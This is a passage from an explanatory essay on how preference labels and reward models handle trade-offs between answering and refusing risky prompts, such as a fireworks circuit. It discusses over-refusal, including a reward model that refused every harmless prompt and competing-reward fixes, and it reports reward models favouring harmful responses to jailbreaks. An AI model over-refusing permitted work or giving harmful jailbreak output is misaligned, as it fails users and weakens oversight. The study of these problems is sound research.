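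One objection is that no exact ratio exists. The formula requires a unit that measures both an hour of one person's time and another person's injury. Chang argues that if values lack a common unit, methods such as cost-benefit analysis are at best crude guides to rational choice. Treating benefit as a single value does not solve the problem, because someone who believes that only pleasure matters may still be unable to rank two pleasures that differ in both quality and amount.

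But the objection goes too far if it rules out all comparisons between people. Under the Pareto rule, we could never rank a guess that "football" means the NFL against a clarifying question, because the guess is worse for people who meant soccer and the question delays people who meant the NFL. Most of us can see that a few seconds' delay for one person matters less than a wrong answer for another.

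Rough comparisons are often enough to rank two responses by expected benefit, even when the choice looks difficult. Suppose any ratio from 1,000 to 1,000,000 is reasonable for the injury and the hour. If one user in ten would cause an injury, the left-hand side is 9, which is below every ratio in the range, so the refusal is better. If one in ten million would, it is about 10 million, which is above every ratio, so the answer is better. Which response is better depends on the ratio only when the left-hand side falls within the range, as it does at one in 100,000.

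Another objection is that expected benefit may be the wrong covering value. Someone might hold that a model shouldn't help an attacker even if the total benefit to other users is larger. That person can't use the formula to decide which response is better. Chang similarly argues that we can't find out which of two acts is morally better by inventing a new standard, "schmorally better", that happens to rank them.

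Chang allows that a person who has to act can reasonably switch to a covering value under which the options can be compared. A developer could adopt expected benefit as a working rule for prompts like the fireworks one, and annotators could apply it consistently. Their labels would then record which response had the greater expected benefit, but people who also care about other values could still deny that it was the better response.

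## What does a single reward score assume, and when does it fail?

A reward model reduces annotators' judgements to one number per response, whatever covering value they apply. Using one number assumes that the preferences behind the labels are complete and transitive. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two responses, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

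Preferences based on scores are always complete and transitive. They are complete because two scores are either equal or one is higher, and transitive because if rA ≥ rB and rB ≥ rC, then rA ≥ rC. So scores can't leave a pair unranked or rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Conversely, if someone's preferences over a finite set of responses are complete and transitive, scoring each response by the number of responses it is at least as good as will reproduce those preferences exactly.

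The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that score differences add up. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer a refusal to a clarifying question, and 73% prefer the question to a guess. Each result corresponds to a score difference of 1, so the refusal must score 2 more than the guess, and the model predicts that 88% prefer the refusal to the guess. The real figure could differ even if every annotator's preferences are complete and transitive.

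### Preferences without completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of rational choice assumes completeness, although both had doubts about it. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version without this axiom, which Aumann called "perhaps the most questionable" in the theory. Other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for ideal reasoning. Someone who has thought carefully about two options and still can't rank them need not have made a mistake.

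An incomplete preference needs several scores instead of one. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, trace this idea to Ok (2002), who represented incomplete preferences with several utility functions, and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), who showed that the other axioms of utility theory can stay. The rule is that

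A is at least as good as B exactly when uᵢ(A) ≥ uᵢ(B) for every utility uᵢ

If A is higher on one utility and B is higher on another, the person doesn't prefer either one but isn't indifferent between them. In a correction to the original paper, Aumann (1964) withdrew one theorem as stated, but showed that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preference.

Here is how two utilities might describe the fireworks responses.

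| Response | Usefulness to the user | Protection of others |
|---|---|---|
| o3's circuit | 7 | 2 |
| The same circuit without a repeated paragraph | 7.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5's refusal | 3 | 8 |

The shortened circuit is better than the original, but neither is better or worse than the refusal. A weighted total would also rank the shortened circuit above the original, but it would rank both against the refusal too. With a weight of 60% on usefulness, the original circuit and the refusal tie at 5.0, and deleting a paragraph from the circuit raises its score to 5.12, above the refusal. With any other weight, either the original circuit or the refusal is ahead before the deletion.

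Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that using a separate utility for each value can make easy choices look hard. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake each do better by some standard, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Each utility can instead be a complete way of weighing all the values, such as one exchange rate from the earlier range for an injury and an hour's work. Eating the cake loses under every reasonable weighting, so the choice no longer looks hard.

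Using several utilities relaxes completeness but keeps transitivity, because if A is at least as good as B on every utility, and B is at least as good as C on every utility, then A is at least as good as C on every utility. Real choices may violate both assumptions. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, found both violations together in its data.

### Three causes of a 50–50 split

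If annotators split evenly between o3's circuit and GPT-5's refusal, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses equal scores. At least three situations could produce this split.

| Cause | What annotators think | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The responses are equally good | Use either |
| Opposed groups | Half firmly prefer the circuit and half the refusal | Find out why they disagree and whose view should count |
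| Incomparability | Neither is better, and they aren't equally good | Decide on other grounds which to use |

Equal scores correctly describe indifference, but they are misleading when groups of annotators have opposite preferences or when the responses are incomparable, because reinforcement learning favours whichever response scores even slightly higher. If better formatting slightly raises the circuit's score, training will favour answering, even though the formatting may not have helped the annotators choose between the responses.

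A single person can also be torn between two options without being indifferent. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model someone with several weighted priorities and separately add up the evidence for the first option (s₁) and the second (s₂). The total, s₁ + s₂, measures how much is at stake, and the balance, s₁ − s₂, measures how far the evidence favours one side. The person is indifferent if the total is below some threshold, and in conflict if the total is above it but the balance is too small a fraction of the total.

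The table sets the threshold for the total at 0.05 and requires a balance of at least 20% of the total for a clear preference.

| Comparison | s₁ | s₂ | Total | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical refusals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | Indifference |
| Circuit and refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Conflict |
| Improved circuit and original circuit | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Prefers the improved circuit |
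| Improved circuit and refusal | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.06 | Conflict |

A balance of 0.06 is enough to choose between two circuits, but when one option is the refusal, it is only 7% of the evidence. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the balance, so it makes the same prediction for both comparisons.

Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are a special case in which conflict doesn't affect people's choices and each case can be judged in isolation. The second assumption can also fail. An annotator who wants a chatbot to treat similar users alike can't tell from one fireworks pair whether refusing is right, because that depends on what the chatbot tells everyone else. They show that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind. Their own examples are mostly simpler decisions, such as which of two groups a runaway trolley should spare.

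### A test with an improved answer

One more comparison can distinguish indifference from the other causes. It applies the small-improvement argument to annotators:

1. Annotators split 50–50 between an answer and a refusal.
2. They prefer an improved version of the answer to the original by 90% to 10%.
3. They compare the improved answer with the refusal.

The original answer and the refusal have equal scores, and the improved answer scores ln 9, or about 2.2, more than either. The Bradley-Terry model therefore has to predict a 90% chance that the improved answer is preferred in the last comparison.

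This prediction is correct if the annotators were indifferent, because anything better than one of two equally good responses is also better than the other. But if half the annotators firmly believe the model should refuse, clearer writing will change few minds, and the result can stay near 50%. It can also stay there if annotators find the strategies incomparable, because clearer writing still gives them too little reason to choose the answer over the refusal.

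Real annotators may be a mixture. If a share f is indifferent and everyone else still splits evenly, the improved answer should win 0.5 + 0.4f of the votes. A result of 62% would suggest about 30% of annotators were indifferent.

If annotators split evenly between a refusal and an answer, and still split evenly after the answer is improved, but 90% prefer the improved answer to the original, no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three comparisons. When each comparison appears equally often in the training data, the best fit gives the refusal a score of 0, the improved answer about 0.58 and the original about −0.58. The model then predicts that 64% prefer the improved answer to the refusal and 64% prefer the refusal to the original, instead of 50% each time. It also predicts that only 76% prefer the improved answer to the original, instead of 90%. Training on such scores would favour whichever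 strategy had the more polished examples.

When annotators split between two strategies, they may belong to groups with opposed preferences, or they may find the strategies incomparable. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated choices by the same annotators. People with a firm view should choose the same strategy each time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may pick at random and later reverse the choice.

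Neither pattern is conclusive. An annotator who finds two responses incomparable may choose the refusal whenever in doubt, which looks the same as a firm preference. An annotator who wavers may just be unsure who sent the prompt, as noted earlier.

No published study appears to have run this test on chatbot responses. The experiment in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons measured how often they changed their choices, but it didn't include improved versions.

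AI judges would be poor substitutes for the annotators. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked two models to compare bundles of items using someone's stated preferences. When those preferences didn't determine an answer, the models almost never gave the correct reply, "can't decide". They got every matched comparison with a definite answer right. Rewriting the preferences in ordinary language didn't help.

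A model's own choices may not follow a single ranking either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) collected pairwise choices from open-weight models on city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas, and found that several orderings predicted those choices better than a single ordering did.

### Majorities that form a cycle

A group's preferences can be intransitive even if each member's preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose a model can respond to the fireworks prompt by refusing, asking what the circuit is for, or answering in full. Three annotators rank these responses as follows.

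| Annotator | First | Second | Third | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Ask | Answer | Wants to minimise risk |
| Ben | Ask | Answer | Refuse | Wants context, but thinks most users are harmless |
| Chloe | Answer | Refuse | Ask | Thinks attackers will lie, so asking only wastes time |

Ana and Chloe prefer refusing to asking, Ana and Ben prefer asking to answering, and Ben and Chloe prefer answering to refusing. Each strategy loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can match all three majorities. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three strategies equal scores and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, but the actual split for each pair is 67–33.

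Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is tied, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A). Three responses can be ranked in six ways. If every mix of those rankings in the population is equally likely, about 6% of mixes produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% if at least three annotators rank the responses independently under certain random models.

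Those random models probably overstate the problem for a choice between a few strategies. With three responses, a cycle can arise only if each one is somebody's last choice. If everyone saw a clarifying question as a compromise between answering and refusing, nobody would rank it last, and the majority preferences couldn't form a cycle. Chloe's ranking is plausible, though, because some annotators in the safety study described earlier objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics.

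A cycle also matters less if the best response isn't part of it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The Bradley-Terry model would still give the fourth response the highest score, even though it couldn't reproduce the majorities among the other three.

### Hidden context and average win rates

Pooled labels come from people with different values, different guesses about the user and sometimes different instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such labels ranks responses by their average win rate against all the alternatives, which is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule.

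Suppose 60% of annotators rank a full answer first, a redirection second and a direct refusal last, while the other 40% rank the redirection first, the direct refusal second and the full answer last.

| Response | Against the answer | Against the redirection | Against the direct refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Redirection | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Direct refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

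The redirection gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer the answer over both the redirection and the direct refusal. If the direct refusal weren't in the data, the answer would score highest. So a strategy's score can depend on whether the developer included another response, even one that everyone considers worse than the redirection.

Merging the labels by majority vote would also put the answer first, because it would win both of its comparisons outright. This helps explain why reward learning follows majorities when each comparison has only one annotator, a result that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes to Xiao and colleagues. With one label per pair, a response either wins or loses each comparison, and if there is no cycle, counting wins gives the same ranking as the individual comparisons.

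The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and scores can take any value. A real reward model is usually trained on only a few responses to each prompt and must generalise from other prompts, so its scores follow the average win rate only approximately.

The response with the higher average win rate can also have the lower average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but a minority lose information that could determine whether they can afford college. The cause is the same as in the earlier example, in which 60% of annotators voted against a clarifying question.

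No method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 if the model answers rather than refuses, and 40% lose 1. Answering has an average benefit of 0.2. If the 40% lose 10 instead, the average is −3.4, but the vote is still 60% to 40% for answering. Any algorithm that uses only the votes has to treat the two populations alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

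Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which the learned ranking does match average benefit. In essence, hidden context must add the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every response. This might be roughly true of two explanations of photosynthesis. It is much less plausible for the fireworks pair, because the circuit's value depends heavily on whether the user is a hobbyist or an attacker, while the value of a refusal may vary much less.

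An experiment shows how hidden context can affect refusals. In Anthropic's public preference data, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response.

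| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model was trained on both kinds of label, without information about which question each annotator had answered, and it often favoured a response that was helpful to an attacker. The team also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response. With one kind of label, the response explained 77% or 89% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind, but with both kinds it explained only 53%. A range of scores can therefore reveal that the labels mix different judgements, even if nobody recorded each annotator's instructions.

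### A fourth label

Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model so that an annotator can choose between four labels, namely A preferred, B preferred, indifferent and incomparable. Each response has a utility for each objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the utilities of A minus those of B. The four labels get these scores:

- A preferred: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- B preferred: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
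- Indifferent: α
- Incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of a label is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The parameters α and β represent how readily the annotator uses the labels "indifferent" and "incomparable", and γ represents sensitivity to conflict. The score for "incomparable" rises when the objectives point in different directions or differ greatly in size. With more than two objectives, the formula uses the standard deviation of the differences.

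The table uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, with usefulness and protection of others as the objectives.

| Comparison of A with B | δ₁ | δ₂ | A preferred | B preferred | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on both objectives | 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| A better on both | 3 | 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Circuit with refusal | 3 | −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| Improved circuit with refusal | 5.2 | −3 | 12% | 1% | 11% | 75% |

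An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that summed the utilities would predict a 50–50 split for both the equal pair and the circuit-refusal pair. The new model predicts different labels for the two pairs, but it doesn't classify every trade-off as incomparable. If A were 20 points better on one objective and 1 point worse on the other, the model would predict a preference for A 89% of the time.

When annotators choose a side, the model still relies on a single total, because the odds of preferring A to B are exp(δ₁ + δ₂). Among annotators who prefer either the improved circuit or the refusal, it predicts that 90% choose the circuit. Its advantage over Bradley-Terry in the test with an improved answer therefore depends on annotators using the label "incomparable". With one objective and neither of the extra labels, the model becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry.

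Drago and colleagues also prove that no suitable model of this kind can have a convex loss. The loss for a label is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. A loss is *convex* if its value midway between any two points is never greater than the average of its values at those points. Convexity is useful because an algorithm that reaches a low point on a convex curve has found the lowest value.

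For a large x, "incomparable" should be the most likely label when the differences are (x, −x) or (−x, x), and "indifferent" should be the most likely at their midpoint, (0, 0). In the table, the loss for "incomparable" is 0.45 at both (3, −3) and (−3, 3), but 1.74 at (0, 0). This loss is not convex, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

A model might try to avoid this by keeping the probability of "incomparable" constant along the line. That fails too:

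1. If the loss for "incomparable" is convex and remains bounded in both directions, its probability must equal some constant c along the whole line. "Indifferent" is more likely than c in the middle, so c is less than 1/2.
2. Far out in either direction, "indifferent" is less likely than c, so its loss has risen. A convex loss that has started to rise keeps rising without limit, so the probability of "indifferent" approaches zero at both ends.
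3. The labels "A preferred" and "B preferred" must then share a probability of 1 − c at each end, which is more than they had in the middle. If one of them becomes more likely in one direction, convexity makes its probability approach zero in the other. So one of them takes the whole 1 − c at one end, and the other takes it at the opposite end.
4. "Incomparable" must still be the likeliest label at each end, so c is greater than 1 − c and therefore greater than 1/2. This contradicts the first step.

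For language models, losing convexity may matter less than it seems, because training a large neural network is already a non-convex problem.

What the model learns may be harder to interpret. A developer has to specify the number of objectives in advance. With two, the labels don't show which learned utility stands for usefulness and which for protection. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the labels equally well. Annotators may also choose "incomparable" because a prompt confuses them, but the model treats that label as a conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues illustrate the method in a simple grid world, not with chatbot responses.

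### Does a system need a ranking to act?

Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI safety requires systems that can represent incomplete preferences. They analyse a game in which an AI system infers a person's preferences from their choices. The system can act immediately, leave the decision to the person, or do nothing. If the person is fully rational, the system is always willing to leave the decision to them. If the person makes mistakes, the system may have less reason to do so, and it stays under human control only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

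Someone who has to choose between incomparable options may look irrational in this game. If an annotator picks the circuit on Monday and the refusal on Tuesday, a system that assumes completeness will conclude either that the annotator is indifferent or that at least one choice was a mistake. If it infers a mistake, it might trust the annotator's judgement less, even though the choices differed only because the form had no "neither" option. The argument applies most directly to systems that decide for themselves when to consult a person, which an ordinary reward model does not do.

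An obvious reply is that a system has to do something. A chatbot given the fireworks prompt must respond somehow, and even "I can't decide" would leave the user without a circuit. Reinforcement learning also usually needs a number for each response. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car that combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one weighted cost and takes the path that minimizes it. Engineers choose the weights by testing what works, and according to Wang, nobody claims that the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

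But a system can choose a response without a complete ranking. It could discard any response that is worse than another on every utility, then pick one of the rest. It can also choose when preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues discuss Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on the probability that people prefer one response to another. For Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes, its solution would be to refuse, ask and answer a third of the time each.

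Random choice has serious drawbacks for a prompt like this one. Two hobbyists with the same question would get different treatment, and an attacker could resend the prompt until the circuit appeared. A developer therefore has good reason to follow one policy consistently, and a single score is a convenient way to do that. But if the strategies are incomparable, the score reflects the developer's decision about what the model should do, and annotators' labels can't show that the favoured response was better.

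## Can the comparison be made well defined by changing how it is asked or modelled?

If a single score can't show why annotators chose one strategy over another, developers can change the question they ask, the labels they record or the model that learns from those labels. These changes solve different problems. For example, clear rules help when nobody has defined "better", but annotators can't use them to work out how many people who send the fireworks prompt plan to hurt someone.

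### Replacing "better" with written rules

A developer can set the covering value by writing rules for when a model should refuse, ask or answer. Annotators then judge which response follows the rules more closely. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation instead asks annotators for their own views.

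They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, with different instructions for each group.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the short definition didn't help at all. An instruction to choose the more helpful and harmless response is closer to the short definition.

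People also agree fairly well about whether a chatbot has broken a specific rule. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six annotators and an AI judge decide whether responses violated a named rule. The judge matched the annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa = 0.71). Both studies asked about one text and one standard, which is easier than weighing two responses against a long policy.

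### Rules as part of the reward

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) put the rules directly into the training reward. Their policy assigns each category of request a response type: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal for topics such as self-harm, or compliance. The strategy is therefore set before anyone compares two responses.

A language model then grades each response on narrow statements, such as whether it apologises, criticises the user or contains forbidden content. The reward is

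total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the φ terms are the grader's estimated probabilities that particular statements are true. The team fitted the weights, w, so that the total would rank example responses in the order the policy required. If a prompt calls for a refusal, a short, polite refusal should rank above a judgemental one, which should rank above a response with forbidden content.

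The researchers then judged responses from three models without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either one is low. The rule-based model had the best F1 score, but the people who wrote the safety labels also had detailed guidelines and several months of experience with similar guidelines, so the comparison isn't simply between rules and no rules.

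Part of the difficulty was turning the annotators' labels into a reward model. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts included a refusal marked as a bad response, and the first model trained on it refused every harmless test prompt. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before running the comparison in the table. Annotators can therefore apply a rule correctly and still produce data that trains a model to behave differently from the rule.

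The rules also left some uncertainty about which strategy a prompt required. Human labels matched 85% of the automatic system's labels for compliance, 90% for brief refusals and 96% for sympathetic refusals.

Written rules shift the choice of values to whoever writes them. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on a policy, and do not study how to design it. A different choice of values can reverse a label even if nobody's opinion of the responses changes. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI used to require outright refusal of prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Its newer policy depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, and permits a broad overview of how car thieves work. An annotator comparing that overview with a refusal might have had to choose the refusal under the old policy and the overview under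 the new one.

A written policy at least makes the choice visible. Röttger and colleagues point out that people can examine and challenge a belief when it appears in guidelines, but not when it is hidden in thousands of individual labels.

### When the rules conflict

A long policy can contain rules that conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, by generating hundreds of thousands of requests that force a trade-off between two values. For some requests for risky information, complying broke the safety rules and refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions. The fireworks prompt creates the same kind of conflict.

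They also gave the full spec to three AI judges and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of them, with an overall kappa of 0.42. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge approved because the spec allows a model to push back politely, but another objected because it also lets users transform their own material. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

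Rules can also fail to show which of several compliant responses is better. When a user asked how to make self-defence tools, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed every response.

Shorter rules aren't necessarily easier to apply. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open-weight models judged real conversations against 56 rules adapted from a constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the cases. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since five judges who each depart independently from a shared view 13% of the time will disagree on about half of all cases. But for two rules, including one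 about wanting only what benefits humanity, the models disagreed in more than 85% of cases. By the same calculation, each model would have to depart from the shared view about a third of the time.

Telling every judge to read a rule the same way, whether narrowly or broadly, usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. So did rewriting ambiguous rules, in a separate test. Both methods make verdicts more predictable, but agreement on a narrow reading doesn't show that it is right. More detailed instructions don't always help either. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to clinical questions, they could improve an AI judge's agreement with experts about correctness, but simpler instructions worked better for relevance.

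Perhaps no set of rules can avoid both conflicts and gaps. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to apply 21 principles separately to response pairs from two safety datasets. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured opposite responses. Adding principles would cover more pairs but probably create more conflicts, while removing controversial ones would leave more pairs without guidance.

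Even when every applicable principle favoured the same response, human annotators had chosen the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in a dataset from Peking University. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such choices as misreading or ignoring the principles. That seems too harsh, because neither dataset's annotators had worked from these 21 principles. The figures show how often their labels disagreed with GPT-4o's application of the principles, not how well people follow rules they have been given.

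A reward model can also take the rule as an input. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to score responses by whatever principle accompanies them. A developer could score the fireworks responses once for how well they explain the circuit and again for how well they protect strangers, without training two models. In the benchmark for this method, two people agreed 89% of the time about whether a ranking followed its stated principle (kappa = 0.57). However, the principles mostly concern content, structure, logic, style and tone, so this is weak evidence about rules for refusing.

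### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers can ask annotators separately which response is more helpful and which is safer, instead of writing one rule for the overall choice. This prevents disagreements that arise only because some annotators were judging helpfulness and others safety.

In its early work, Anthropic collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 2023, a Peking University project called Safe RLHF trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The Peking University dataset that Buyl and colleagues studied records which response is more helpful, which is safer and which is better overall. The overall preferences ranked 25.6% of pairs of principles differently than the helpfulness labels did, and 32.1% differently than the safety labels did. The annotators may therefore have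 given more weight to helpfulness than to safety, but the standard errors are about four percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Training usually requires combining the separate scores into one, which brings the conflict back. For example, a grader might give the circuit 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, and the redirection 0.45 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

| Method of combining | Circuit | Redirection | Winner |
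|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 0.48 | 0.45 | Circuit |
| Average them equally | 0.70 | 0.725 | Redirection |
| Give helpfulness two thirds of the weight | 0.73 | 0.63 | Circuit |
| Require a safety score of 0.9, then compare helpfulness | Excluded | 0.45 | Redirection |

The annotators' judgements are the same in every row. Yuan and colleagues multiply the scores, Safe RLHF imposes a limit, and Mu and colleagues add weighted terms. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of fitting them to the policy, their models generally refused more harmless requests, though some were also safer.

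The F1 score in the earlier table also combines two criteria. It ranks the rule-based model above the model trained on human safety labels, even though the model trained on human labels produced no forbidden content. Someone who considers a dangerous response much worse than an unnecessary refusal could reasonably reverse that ranking.

Keeping the scores separate during evaluation avoids this choice but can make comparisons harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues report each model's helpfulness only for its safe responses. If one model gives unsafe responses to the hardest prompts, those prompts drop out of its helpfulness average, so two models' averages can cover different prompts.

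### Competing rewards against over-refusal

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* applies opposed rewards to two parts of a reasoning model's output, the intermediate steps and the final answer that follows them. On harmful prompts, the method rewards the steps for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe. A model that has explored how a request could cause harm may be better at telling dangerous requests from ones that only look alarming.

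When the whole output was credited with the sum of the two rewards, the reasoning grew more harmful throughout training, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. Training became stable when each part of the output received only its own reward. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals among the open models of its class and size. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained by an earlier method.

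This addresses a weakness in how models reason about risky prompts, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. As with *WildReward*, someone first has to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and how they classify the fireworks prompt determines whether the model learns to favor a safe answer or a helpful one.

### Recording more than a winner

Most preference labels don't show whether the annotator found two responses equally good, couldn't tell which was better, or thought each was better in an important way. An annotation form could offer these as three separate options.

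Annotators would use a single "cannot compare" button both when they are confused and when the objectives really conflict, and the fourth-label model described earlier can't tell these cases apart. Drago and colleagues also note that developers commonly discard pairs that annotators can't rank. This removes information about where the objectives conflict.

Annotators can also record their reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they note which guideline they applied to each item, because most datasets keep only the label. For the fireworks pair, one annotator might cite a rule against giving operational details and another a rule to assume good intentions. The developer would then know that the rules need an order of priority. These notes aren't a perfect record of how people decided, because people can easily justify a choice afterwards, as the participants did when they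 defended responses they had rejected.

Annotators might also use "cannot compare" to save effort, especially if they are paid for each pair. Suppose 10% of pairs are truly incomparable and annotators correctly mark 80% of those. If they also use the label on 10% of the other pairs to avoid reading carefully, it will appear on 8% + 9% = 17% of all pairs, and more than half of those labels will be wrong.

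Requiring annotators to give a short reason for marking two responses incomparable would make that option less attractive as a shortcut. Developers could also include test pairs in which one response is a damaged copy of the other. An annotator who repeatedly calls these pairs incomparable is probably not reading them. The tests may still underestimate how often annotators take the shortcut, because they have more reason to avoid a long argument about refusals than an easy comparison.

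Annotators may also make the opposite error, choosing a winner when they see no basis for one because they think the developer expects decisive answers. None of these studies measured how often people would misuse the label in either direction. A trial could pay some annotators by the pair and others by the hour, then compare how often each group used the label.

### Predicting how far judgements spread

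A developer who has several labels per pair can train a reward model to predict disagreement. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues replaced each response's single score with a bell curve. Its mean, μ, represents how good annotators think the response is on average, and its standard deviation, σ, represents how much their judgments differ.

The difference between the scores of responses A and B also follows a bell curve, with

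mean = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The correlation, ρ, accounts for annotators' tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, the team set it higher for pairs that more annotators had called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same cutoffs, with negative signs, apply to preferences for B. Training adjusts the curves so that the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' labels.

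Suppose two pairs of responses each have equal means and no correlation. Both responses have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second.

| Predicted label | Narrow curves | Wide curves |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 24% |
| A slightly better | 12% | 17% |
| Tie | 76% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 12% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 24% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would predict a 50–50 split for both pairs, while the new model predicts mild indifference for one and strong disagreement for the other.

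To find contested pairs, the team calculated |μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB), where λ sets how much the spread counts. A low value suggests disagreement. They trained a second kind of model to predict the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if the model predicts that ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely.

The table shows how often each model chose the response that annotators preferred, and its AUROC for spotting strongly contested pairs. The earlier test of single-score models on contested pairs also used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

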